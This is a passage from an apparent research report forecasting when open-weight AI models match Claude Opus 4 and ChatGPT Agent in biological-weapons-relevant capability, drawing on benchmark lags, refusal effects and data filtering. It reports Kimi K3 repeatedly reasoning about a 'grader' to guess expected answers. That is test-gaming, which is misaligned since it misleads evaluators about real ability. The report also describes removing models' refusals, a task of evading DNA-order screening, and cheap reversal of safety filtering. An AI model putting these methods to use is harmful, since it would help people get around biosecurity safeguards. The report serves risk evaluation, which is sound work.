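Eleven of the 15 waits lasted eight months or less. If the waits for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent are like these, there was a 73% chance of a match for Opus 4 by 22 January 2026 and for ChatGPT Agent by 17 March 2026. The chance is 7% at three months, 20% at four, and 93% at 12. It is still 93% at 16 months because the wait for GPT-4 was slightly longer than that. The estimate reaches 100% at 22 months only because 15 cases are too few to include a very long wait.

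The same list can update a forecast as time passes. If no open-weight model had matched Opus 4 by 22 January 2026, the 11 waits of eight months or less would no longer apply. Three of the remaining four ended within 12 months, so the chance of a match by 22 May 2026 would be 75%.

A forecaster can also allow for doubts about the formula's other assumptions. If open-weight models take four months longer to match a system in biology than in general capability, a match within 12 months requires a general lag of eight months or less. The chance that one matches Opus 4 by May 2026 then falls from 93% to 73%. If there is also a 10% chance that nobody publishes suitable weights, it falls to 66%. Both adjustments are invented to show the method, and a real forecast would need evidence for them.

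The fifteen waits are also not all independent, because Llama 3.1 405B ended four of them in one day. A three-month delay at Meta would have lengthened all four. The lengths of some waits depend on small score differences, such as the 0.14 points by which Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking passed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The count excludes Z.ai's GLM-5.1 because Epoch AI's May 2026 table does not show whether its weights are public. Including it would raise the eight-month figure from 73% to 80%. The count also excludes the unfinished waits for GPT-5.4 Pro and later record-holders, which Kimi K3 did not match, and this probably makes the probabilities too high.

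### Claude Opus 4 on the index

The index also provides a direct check of the formula, at least for general capability, because it has scores for Opus 4 and the open-weight models that followed. The next table compares three editions of the index, with published intervals in brackets where available. It includes o3 because ChatGPT Agent has no score of its own.

| Model | Released | October 2025 edition | May 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
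|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 138.27, without extended thinking | 143.37 (140.42–150.37) | 143.02 (140.90–144.49) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, open-weight | 28 May 2025 | 139.63 | 142.19 (139.19–148.16) | 141.97 (139.96–143.38) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, open-weight | 25 July 2025 | – | 145.81 (142.32–152.99) | 144.77 (142.65–147.60) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 144.16, high setting | 147.27 (144.19–154.26) | 147.06 (145.34–148.51) |
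| Kimi K2.5, open-weight | 27 January 2026 | – | 148.22 (145.05–154.59) | 148.22 (146.72–149.39) |

In Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, the first open-weight model to score above Opus 4 is Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. Alibaba released it 64 days after Opus 4, sooner than even the three-month lag predicts.

The formula gave too late a date mainly because it started from Opus 4, which was not the first closed model at its level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from late March 2025, scores 145.07 in the same edition, and o3, from April, scores higher. The open-weight match came about four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, in line with Epoch AI's average lag.

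In the October 2025 edition, Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, a higher score than Opus 4, which came out only six days earlier. This seems to be an even faster match, but the score for Opus 4 comes from runs without extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. R1 is a reasoning model and does this by default.

In the same edition, the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 138.48 without extended thinking and 140.53 with it. If extended thinking had also added two points to Opus 4's score, Opus 4 would have scored slightly above R1. The May 2026 edition gives each model one score for all its settings, and R1 is about a point behind Opus 4. The six-day match therefore seems to result from comparing different modes. The 64-day match appears in both 2026 editions.

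That match isn't certain either, since the intervals for Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking overlap heavily. Qwen may have been a little weaker than Opus 4. It is also possible that R1 equaled Opus 4, in which case the match came within a week.

The May 2026 intervals exaggerate the doubt about which model is ahead. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an interval of 146.38 to 157.62, even though GPT-5's score of 150 anchors the scale. This suggests that part of the uncertainty is about the scale as a whole and shifts all the models' scores together. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5 has no interval, and Opus 4's interval narrows from ten points to less than four but still overlaps with the interval for Alibaba's model.

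### A stand-in for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's o3 is a reasonable stand-in for ChatGPT Agent, because the two scored about the same on several of OpenAI's biology tests. Kimi K2.5 is the earliest open-weight model to score higher than o3 in Epoch AI's full May 2026 table. Moonshot released it on 27 January 2026, 9.4 months after o3 and 6.4 months after ChatGPT Agent.

This date could easily be wrong by a month or two. Kimi K2.5 scores less than a point above o3, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores less than a point below it. Some open-weight models are also missing from the ranking, because Epoch AI only scores models with at least four benchmark results. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant released the same day as DeepSeek-V3.2, has no separate score in the May table.

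More importantly, o3 was probably weaker than the agent. OpenAI had not classified o3 as High in biology, and the agent beat it on SecureBio's questions that needed a literature search. An open-weight model that matches o3 may therefore be weaker than the agent.

GPT-5 can serve as a stricter stand-in for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI did classify its reasoning version as High. Kimi K2.6, the first model listed as open-weight to pass GPT-5 in the May table, came out nine months after ChatGPT Agent. Judging by the two stand-ins, open-weight models matched ChatGPT Agent in general capability between late January and late April 2026. The projection for an eight-month lag, March 2026, is in the middle of that range.

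### Why a match on the index may not be a match in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI did not base their decisions to add safeguards on high general scores. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day, and Sonnet 4 scores 142.57 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, less than a point below Opus 4. Yet Anthropic could rule out the dangerous capability only for Sonnet 4. An open-weight model with a similar score could resemble either one.

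The order of the scores doesn't match the companies' decisions either. o3 scored almost four points higher than Opus 4, but OpenAI released it without the safeguards it later gave ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests and thresholds, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between two Anthropic models.

Models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 on mathematics but 155 overall because it does worse on other benchmarks. If an open-weight model were five points weaker in biology than its overall score suggests, it would need about four months to catch up in biology with a closed model that has the same overall score. This assumes it improves by 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has been rising.

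A difference on the index can also matter much more for some tasks than for others. For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots a model's expected result against its index score. The curve is S-shaped, so two extra points can change the result noticeably in the middle but hardly at all near 0% or 100%. When Epoch AI launched the index, five extra points corresponded to roughly double the length of task a model could complete. Nobody has plotted index scores against how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

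These differences can also mean that a match in biology comes earlier than the index suggests. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. An open-weight model trained heavily on biology could therefore match Opus 4 in that field while still scoring well below it on the index.

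## How do open-weight models score on biology tests?

On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025 and o3 early in 2026. There is much less evidence from biology tests. The most direct comparison, published in 2026, covers three laboratory-related tasks. Opus 4 matched two open-weight models on one task and outscored both on another. It refused nearly every attempt at the third, so it has no usable score for that task. There seems to be no direct comparison for ChatGPT Agent, and the closest substitute is a 2025 comparison between o3 and OpenAI's own open-weight model.

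### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, a few weeks after it had classified ChatGPT Agent as High. Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests, but this is a poor measure for a model that users can retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

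OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The company first trained a copy of gpt-oss until it refused almost no unsafe requests, which did not noticeably reduce its general ability. It then trained the copy further on biology tasks and on using a web browser, because OpenAI had found in earlier work that browsing raises scores on biological-risk tests.

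For comparison, OpenAI used three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had four tests of its own. One covers tacit knowledge, and in ProtocolQA models have to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. In Gryphon Free Response they write long answers about biological threats, and in TroubleshootingBench, which was new, they explain why an experiment has gone wrong.

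SecureBio ran four more tests, the VCT and three others. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers common laboratory techniques, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with the pathogens that experts worry about most, and World Class Biology (WCB) covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
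|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Higher than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing |

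Even after the extra training, gpt-oss was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures, although the researchers had prepared training material specifically for that skill. It did much better on questions that call for a written answer. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, it scored close to OpenAI's closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind on the two skills, while Wallace and colleagues put the retrained version a point ahead on tacit knowledge.

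If gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing, then R1 with browsing was only about 3 to 5 points behind o3. The browsing version was Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to run on R1. DeepSeek released R1-0528 six weeks after o3 was released.

The study's comparison also favours gpt-oss over the other open-weight models, because OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from the other three. They did not run Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking on SecureBio's tests, because both models came out after that testing was complete.

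OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and cut some collections of biology data by about half, but this seems to have made little difference. Its closed model o4-mini had similar general ability, and OpenAI had not cut that model's biology data in the same way. After both models had the same training not to refuse requests, they scored about the same on biology tests. This also suggests that an attacker would gain little by adding the missing data back. Taking the most common of several answers to each question did not raise the model's scores.

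The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already freely available, but would not significantly advance it. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI cited these findings as part of its reason for publishing the weights.

The study shows how close open-weight models already were to the two reference models in the summer of 2025. An open-weight model given expensive extra training matched o3 on four demanding outside tests less than four months after o3's release. OpenAI rated o3 below High, but ChatGPT Agent did no better than o3 on several of OpenAI's own biology tests.

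### Meta's Code World Model report

Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weight model that Meta built for programming. It has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (11 May 2026) compares CWM with three other open-weight models on several biology tests, including three from SecureBio. The table gives percentages of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals.

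| Test | Human experts | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 101 text-only questions | 22.0 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 40.7 ± 8.3 |
| HPCT | 31.0 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 48.1 ± 8.8 |
| MBCT | 33.0 | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 38.5 ± 6.8 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 47.4 ± 6.2 |
| BioLP-Bench, mistakes in laboratory procedures | – | 17.7 ± 2.7 | 12.5 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 2.6 | 25.0 ± 3.1 |
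| WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology | – | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 86.3 ± 1.9 |

CWM did about as well as the human experts on the three SecureBio tests, and gpt-oss clearly outperformed them. CWM again scored at or below the level of the other models on Meta's private tests, which were built around harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add to the risk from models people could already download.

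Meta tested the models as released. It did no retraining of the kind OpenAI had done, reasoning that a malicious user would probably not be an expert in language models, but it intends to try this in future. This reasoning is weak because the user doesn't have to do the retraining. Wallace and colleagues point out that versions of many open-weight models with their refusals removed are already publicly available. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference to these scores, since the models refused few of Meta's questions, but extra training in biology might have raised them.

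The report appeared in May 2026, but all the comparison models date from 2025. It provides good evidence about gpt-oss but none about the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models that led the open-weight field by then.

### Opus 4 beside Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5

Researchers at SecureBio provided the missing comparison in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight AI models programming tools and, for some tasks, web search, and asked each to complete three tasks. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it tries to get such an order past a supplier's safety screening, as in one of Anthropic's 2025 tests of Opus 4. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA.

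A computer graded the answers and gave partial credit. Each model attempted each task ten times, and the scores exclude attempts the model refused. The ranges in the table are standard errors, which are roughly half as wide as the 95% intervals in Meta's results.

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 71% ± 5 (refused 52%) | 75% ± 2 (refused 1%) | 76% ± 2 (refused none) | 33% ± 12 |
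| Getting past screening | No score (refused 90%) | 44% ± 2 (refused 1%) | 57% ± 2 (refused none) | 22% ± 7 |
| Programming a robot | 93% ± 4 (refused none) | 73% ± 11 (refused none) | 57% ± 13 (refused none) | 20% ± 9 |

On the first task, the differences between the three models are too small to mean much. On the robot task, where none of them refused, Opus 4 is 20 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, but the standard error of that difference is about 12 points, so it could be chance. Opus 4's 36-point lead over Qwen3.5 is less likely to be chance. These results suggest that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released eight months after Opus 4, had caught up on the first task but perhaps not on the robot task.

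All three tasks mostly test the ability to write code, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they cover only part of what a novice would need. The low human scores also make the models look more impressive than they are. The experts were biologists with doctorates or similar experience and at least two years of programming, but some lost points through coding mistakes. Normally, they might have used a dedicated design tool instead of writing a program. They also worked from an earlier version of the instructions.

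OpenAI used tasks from the same benchmark in its 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent. SecureBio has since revised the instructions and some of the scoring, so those results can't go into the table.

### Kimi K3 and later models

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, ran it on benchmarks covering drug development and the analysis of large biological datasets. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model performed close to the level of Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all of them. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which is three generations after Opus 4, about five months earlier.

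LatchBio also noticed that K3 kept referring to a "grader" in its written reasoning, even in tasks that had none, and spent a lot of effort working out what answer the test's author had in mind. LatchBio had not seen this habit in any other model. It could raise K3's scores without making the model more useful for real laboratory problems, which have no answer key.

The broadest comparison of recent models is Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026). Anthropic devised the test, and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, runs it. In each task, a model receives real biological data without the labels and has to recover the missing information, such as where a sample came from. It can write code and query biological databases for up to four hours. The scores below are from 5 November 2026.

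| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, closed | 81.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, closed | 79.3% |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, closed | 71.1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash, open-weight | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open-weight | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, closed | 60.0% |

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.6%, but the leaderboard doesn't show which models have public weights. Vals AI's counts of wrong answers imply that the test has 90 tasks, with three attempts at each. Kimi K3 therefore trails the leader by about eight tasks (8.5 points) and leads GPT-5.6 Sol by little more than one. Vals AI counts a refusal by a developer's biology filter as a failure, which can lower the scores of closed models.

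In SecureBio's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every human expert on the VCT, yet it trails several open-weight models by seven points or more on BioMysteryBench. Skill at analysing data evidently doesn't track skill at practical virology very closely. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as capable of meaningfully helping a person with basic training to make a known weapon, but it would be wrong to conclude from BioMysteryBench that Kimi K3 is close to that capability. The benchmark also has no scores for Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or o3, so it can't show when open-weight models caught up with them.

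### How refusals distort a score

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with earlier models. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the MBCT and 64.7% on the HPCT, well above the human experts on both. Claude Opus 4, by then almost a year old, scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the MBCT and more than 90% of the HPCT.

A tester can count a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out, and the choice can reverse a ranking. A refusal-corrected score covers only the questions a model agreed to answer.

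Suppose a closed model refuses 60 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 24 of the other 40 right, while an open-weight model answers all 100 and gets 50 right. If refusals count as wrong, the open-weight model leads by 50% to 24%. If they don't count, the closed model leads by 60% to 50%.

Without refusals, the closed model's score could differ from both figures, depending on how many of the 60 refused questions it could have answered correctly. If it could have answered 36 correctly, the same rate as on the questions it did answer, it would score 60%. If the refused questions were harder and it could have answered only 24 correctly, it would score 48%, just below the open-weight model.

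When a model refuses enough questions, its corrected score is almost useless for estimating how it would do on the whole test. If Opus 4 had answered exactly a tenth of the HPCT and got 65% of that tenth right, its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 6.5%, if it would have got all the other questions wrong, to 96.5%, if it would have got them all right. Either Opus 4 or GPT-5.5 could therefore be much better, even though Opus 4 has the higher corrected score.

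The same problem affects the fragment-design task in ABC-Bench. Opus 4 scored 71% on the 48% of attempts it did not refuse. Counting refusals as zero would lower its score to 34%, about the same as the human experts and less than half of Kimi K2.5's score. SecureBio's correction is fairer, but it assumes that Opus 4 would have done equally well on the attempts it refused.

The ASL-3 safeguards may have lowered Claude Opus 4's score on ABC-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less dangerous and released without those safeguards, refused nothing and scored 96% on fragment design, 25 points more than Opus 4. Liu and colleagues counted a request as refused if the model declined or Anthropic's servers returned an error, so many of Opus 4's refusals may have come from the classifiers Anthropic added for it. If so, outsiders can't fully measure the abilities of Opus 4 while the safeguards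 that make it a reference model are in place.

Developers can keep refusals from hiding what a model can do by giving testers a version that doesn't refuse. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the version OpenAI planned to release refused the DNA-screening task outright, so it had no score to report. A version without refusals scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on that task. SecureBio has not published a comparison between a version of Opus 4 without refusals and an open-weight model.

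It is also sometimes unclear what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 would sometimes decline a task and then give part of the answer or complete the task. In one set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio left all such attempts out of the corrected score, including those that would have earned points. Excluding attempts this strictly can hide help that a user would have received.

Open-weight models' scores need far less correction for refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and includes a set of questions that a model should not answer for the general public. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of these questions, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them. Refusals therefore create uncertainty mainly in the closed models' scores.

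### Image questions and saturated tests

Even without refusals, two VCT scores may not be comparable if they cover different questions. Many of the 322 questions in the full test need an image, and some open-weight models can only read text, so Meta used a text-only subset of 101.

On the full test, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the expert virologists it was compared with, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects VCT scores, lists Claude Opus 4.1, the successor to Opus 4, at 43%. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss scored 40.7%, close to both, but it answered less than a third of the questions and none with images, so its score is not directly comparable. Its confidence interval is also wide, from 32% to 49%, so it could be well behind both models or slightly ahead.

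Giving a text-only model the full test would not solve the problem. Beam's developers describe a version in which 172 of the 279 questions need an image. A model that got 45% of the text questions right and 3% of the image questions right by guessing would score 19% overall. It would appear worse than the average virologist, although it was about twice as good on written questions.

Saturated tests make models look equal when they aren't. In Meta's results, gpt-oss and Llama 4 Maverick both score above 86% on WMDP-Bio, a tenth of a point apart. On BioLP-Bench, which asks for open-ended answers, gpt-oss is nine points ahead, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Someone who used WMDP-Bio to judge when open-weight models caught up could easily conclude that a weaker model had matched a stronger one.

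The newer tests are starting to reach the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on ABC-Bench's robot task. On SecureBio's four question-and-answer tests, GPT-5.5 outscored essentially every human expert, so comparison with humans can no longer show improvement. The scores could still rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% on the VCT, 60% on the MBCT and 68% on WCB.

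Small differences between reports deserve little weight. SecureBio scored GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on WCB in April. In its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio put the new model's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for the older model. The April test used a pre-release version, which may explain the change. But this six-point difference, for the same model and tester, is larger than the retrained gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek's R1.

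SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard of all its scores, which it also combines into a Bio Capabilities Index using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. It tests every model with identical settings, which removes many of the differences between laboratories' testing methods but can't show how Opus 4 would have answered the questions it refused.

Question-and-answer tests were also only part of what the companies considered in 2025. According to Epoch AI, they made up about 40% of the biological-risk evaluations in Anthropic's model reports and 50% of those in OpenAI's. Much of the rest, including Anthropic's planning trial and specialists' questioning of Opus 4, has no published equivalent for an open-weight model.

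### Has anyone judged an open-weight model to be at the 2025 level?

No developer or public body appears to have announced that an open-weight model has reached the ASL-3 level or High capability in biology. Two developers have published reassuring conclusions about their own models. OpenAI found that even the retrained gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which was below High, though Wallace and colleagues wrote that their study was not meant to be the final decision on the model's risk. Meta placed CWM in the "moderate" category of its own framework. The framework's more serious thresholds cover helping people with low or moderate skill make medium-impact weapons and helping highly skilled people make high-impact ones.

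Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models that people could already download. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equal one is already available, but it is less reassuring over many releases. If each new model scores a few points higher than the best existing open-weight model and its developer calls the increase marginal, scores can eventually pass a fixed threshold without any one release looking like a large step. OpenAI described a similar build-up when it explained why it had classified ChatGPT Agent as High.

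The public institutes have concentrated on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested only Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and the lag that UK AISI published in July 2026 is also for hacking. But governments are paying for biology tests too. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio has a biology research contract with CAISI and a share in a contract to supply biology evaluations to the European Union's AI Office. The institutes may hold results that they consider too sensitive to publish. Their published results don't show whether Kimi K3 has reached the 2025 level.

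SecureBio comes closest to an overall estimate in its work on BioTIER, which puts closed models around four months ahead of open-weight ones. SecureBio also warns that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. The four-month figure is the same as Epoch AI's general estimate, and SecureBio's summary doesn't tie it to a particular biology test. If the figure holds for biology, open-weight models passed both reference models in 2025.

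The companies behind the strongest open-weight models have contributed least to the evidence. Mueller and Donoughe name Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as developers that cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model reports or risk frameworks in 2025. They do not name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai or Xiaomi. These five companies could be using other tests, but none appears to have published an assessment of how far its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Other organisations produced all the scores above for the Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiMo models. None of these comparisons includes Z.ai's GLM models.

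## Why might the lag in biology differ from the general lag?

Several features of biology could make open-weight models match Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent later than the general lag suggests, and several others could make them match sooner. Nobody has measured how many months each effect adds or removes, so the evidence mostly indicates the direction of an effect and only occasionally its rough size.

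Because the two targets are fixed at their 2025 level, anything that has made closed models better at biology since then widens today's score gap but can't delay a match with the older systems.

### Rare knowledge and model size

Fixing a failed virology experiment can depend on details that appear in only a few papers. A model that hasn't stored those details can't reason its way to them as it can to the answer to a mathematics problem. If storing facts takes many parameters, a small open-weight model could match a closed one in mathematics long before it does so in biology.

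*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how recall depends on model size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many asked about the founding years of little-known institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, those with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher, while newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, earlier research found that the size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months.

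OpenAI's o3 answered 76.9% of Li's questions correctly. Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 73.7%, and its successor GLM-5.2, released 14 months after o3, scored 72.2%. On Li's fitted line, the gap between o3 and GLM-5.2 corresponds to roughly a doubling in size. Claude Opus 4 scored only 51.1%, but Li gives no credit for refusals and treats the scores of very cautious models as minimums.

Open-weight models do better on other recall tests. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), recall again rose with model size, and Kimi K2.5 came fourth overall, although nearly all the closed models had a smaller share of false statements. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses questions on which sources disagree, and a complete answer has to include the competing accounts. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5% of the time on average, while the best one with more than a trillion did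 so 52% of the time. Kimi K3 came first among the 32 models, six of which were closed.

Size therefore seems to matter more than whether the weights are public. Small size could have held back a model like gpt-oss-120b, which has about an eighth as many parameters as Kimi K2.5 and would score about 15 points lower on Li's line. Size is a much weaker reason to expect a delay now that developers publish models with a trillion parameters or more. All three tests cover general knowledge, and nobody has shown that laboratory knowledge follows the same pattern.

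### What open-weight developers train for

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but no program can check whether a piece of advice would have saved a failing cell culture. A developer with little computing power therefore has good reason to concentrate on subjects where answers are easy to check, and its models would then reach a given level in biology later than their general scores suggest.

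Open-weight models have caught up fastest on coding and similar work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran separate sets of tests for successive periods of AI development. On reasoning tests, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. On more recent tests of coding, web research and office tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each period. None of the recent tests covers biology, so the faster pace may not apply there.

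Closed developers have put more effort into biology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that OpenAI released to selected partners in April 2026. It comes with software that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and it beat GPT-5.4 on six of 11 laboratory-related tasks. NTI also expects the gap between open and proprietary biology models to widen because companies increasingly train on data they don't share. Open-weight models could therefore take longer to match the closed models of 2026, but these developments came too late to make Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent more capable.

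A longer lag in biology is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kimi K3's results on BioMysteryBench and on LatchBio's drug-development tests are evidence against a large weakness in computational biology. They are less informative about practical laboratory work, which is harder to turn into training exercises.

### Working without instructions

Open-weight models may also depend more than closed models on being told how to do a task. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 closed and eight open-weight models on 56 brain-scan analysis tasks. Each model attempted every task with a protocol naming the software, steps and settings, and again with only the goal, the data and a description of the required output. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

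| Models | With the protocol | Without the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Range of closed models | 0.935–0.994 | 0.810–0.949 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Range of open-weight models | 0.497–0.845 | 0.125–0.658 |

Withholding the protocol cut correctness by an average of 0.38 for the open-weight models and 0.09 for the closed ones. The loss was greatest on tasks with several steps. For the three best open-weight models, correctness fell by 0.61 on those tasks and by 0.14 on tasks that needed a single tool.

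If the same thing happens in biology, a test that supplies the protocol makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. A novice may not know which protocol to ask for, so results from tests that don't supply one are closer to the situation that worried Anthropic and OpenAI. Open-weight models would then match closed ones on ordinary tests before they could help a novice as much.

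However, Zhong and colleagues ran the open-weight models on local machines, and the largest had 122 billion parameters. They did not test Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model of that class, while the closed models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The result may therefore reflect the difference between small and large models. On BioMysteryBench, which also leaves the choice of method to the model, Kimi K3 was not far behind the leader. Zhong and colleagues ran each model only once under each condition, which makes small differences unreliable, but a gap as wide as 0.38 against 0.09 is unlikely to be due to chance.

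NIBench is good evidence that, when analyzing brain scans, smaller open-weight models are worse at choosing a sequence of steps and noticing when one has gone wrong. Virology requires the same skills, but NIBench is weak evidence about how any of these models would do there, because the working conditions are so different. All of NIBench's tasks happen on a computer, where a model can run a program, read the error message and try again within minutes. In a virology laboratory, an experiment may take days to fail, the cause may be something a person did by hand, and the model receives only what that person reports.

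### Filtering the training data

Developers can also deliberately delay a match by removing hazardous material from the training data. A model trained without this material has little dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. Safeguards added after training usually discourage the model from using such knowledge but leave it in place, which is one reason they are so easy to remove.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller set used at the end. The milder filter did the same to the main set, but a second model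 reviewed the flagged documents in the final set, and the filter dropped only 4.96% of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

On one version of a test of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as safeguards added after training, which other researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps.

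Even so, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filtering would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues also consider the extra computing cheap, but think suitable text may be hard to get. The collection they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. Whether filtering delays an attacker by weeks or years therefore depends on how easily the attacker can find the right text and the skill to use it, which neither group measured.

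Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. They point out that a model that only repeats what a search returns may offer little uplift, since a person could have searched without it.

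These experiments used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, and the researchers stopped once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. gpt-oss-120b scored 86% on the same questions. The results may not apply to a model hundreds of times larger that can use reasoning to make up for gaps in its knowledge.

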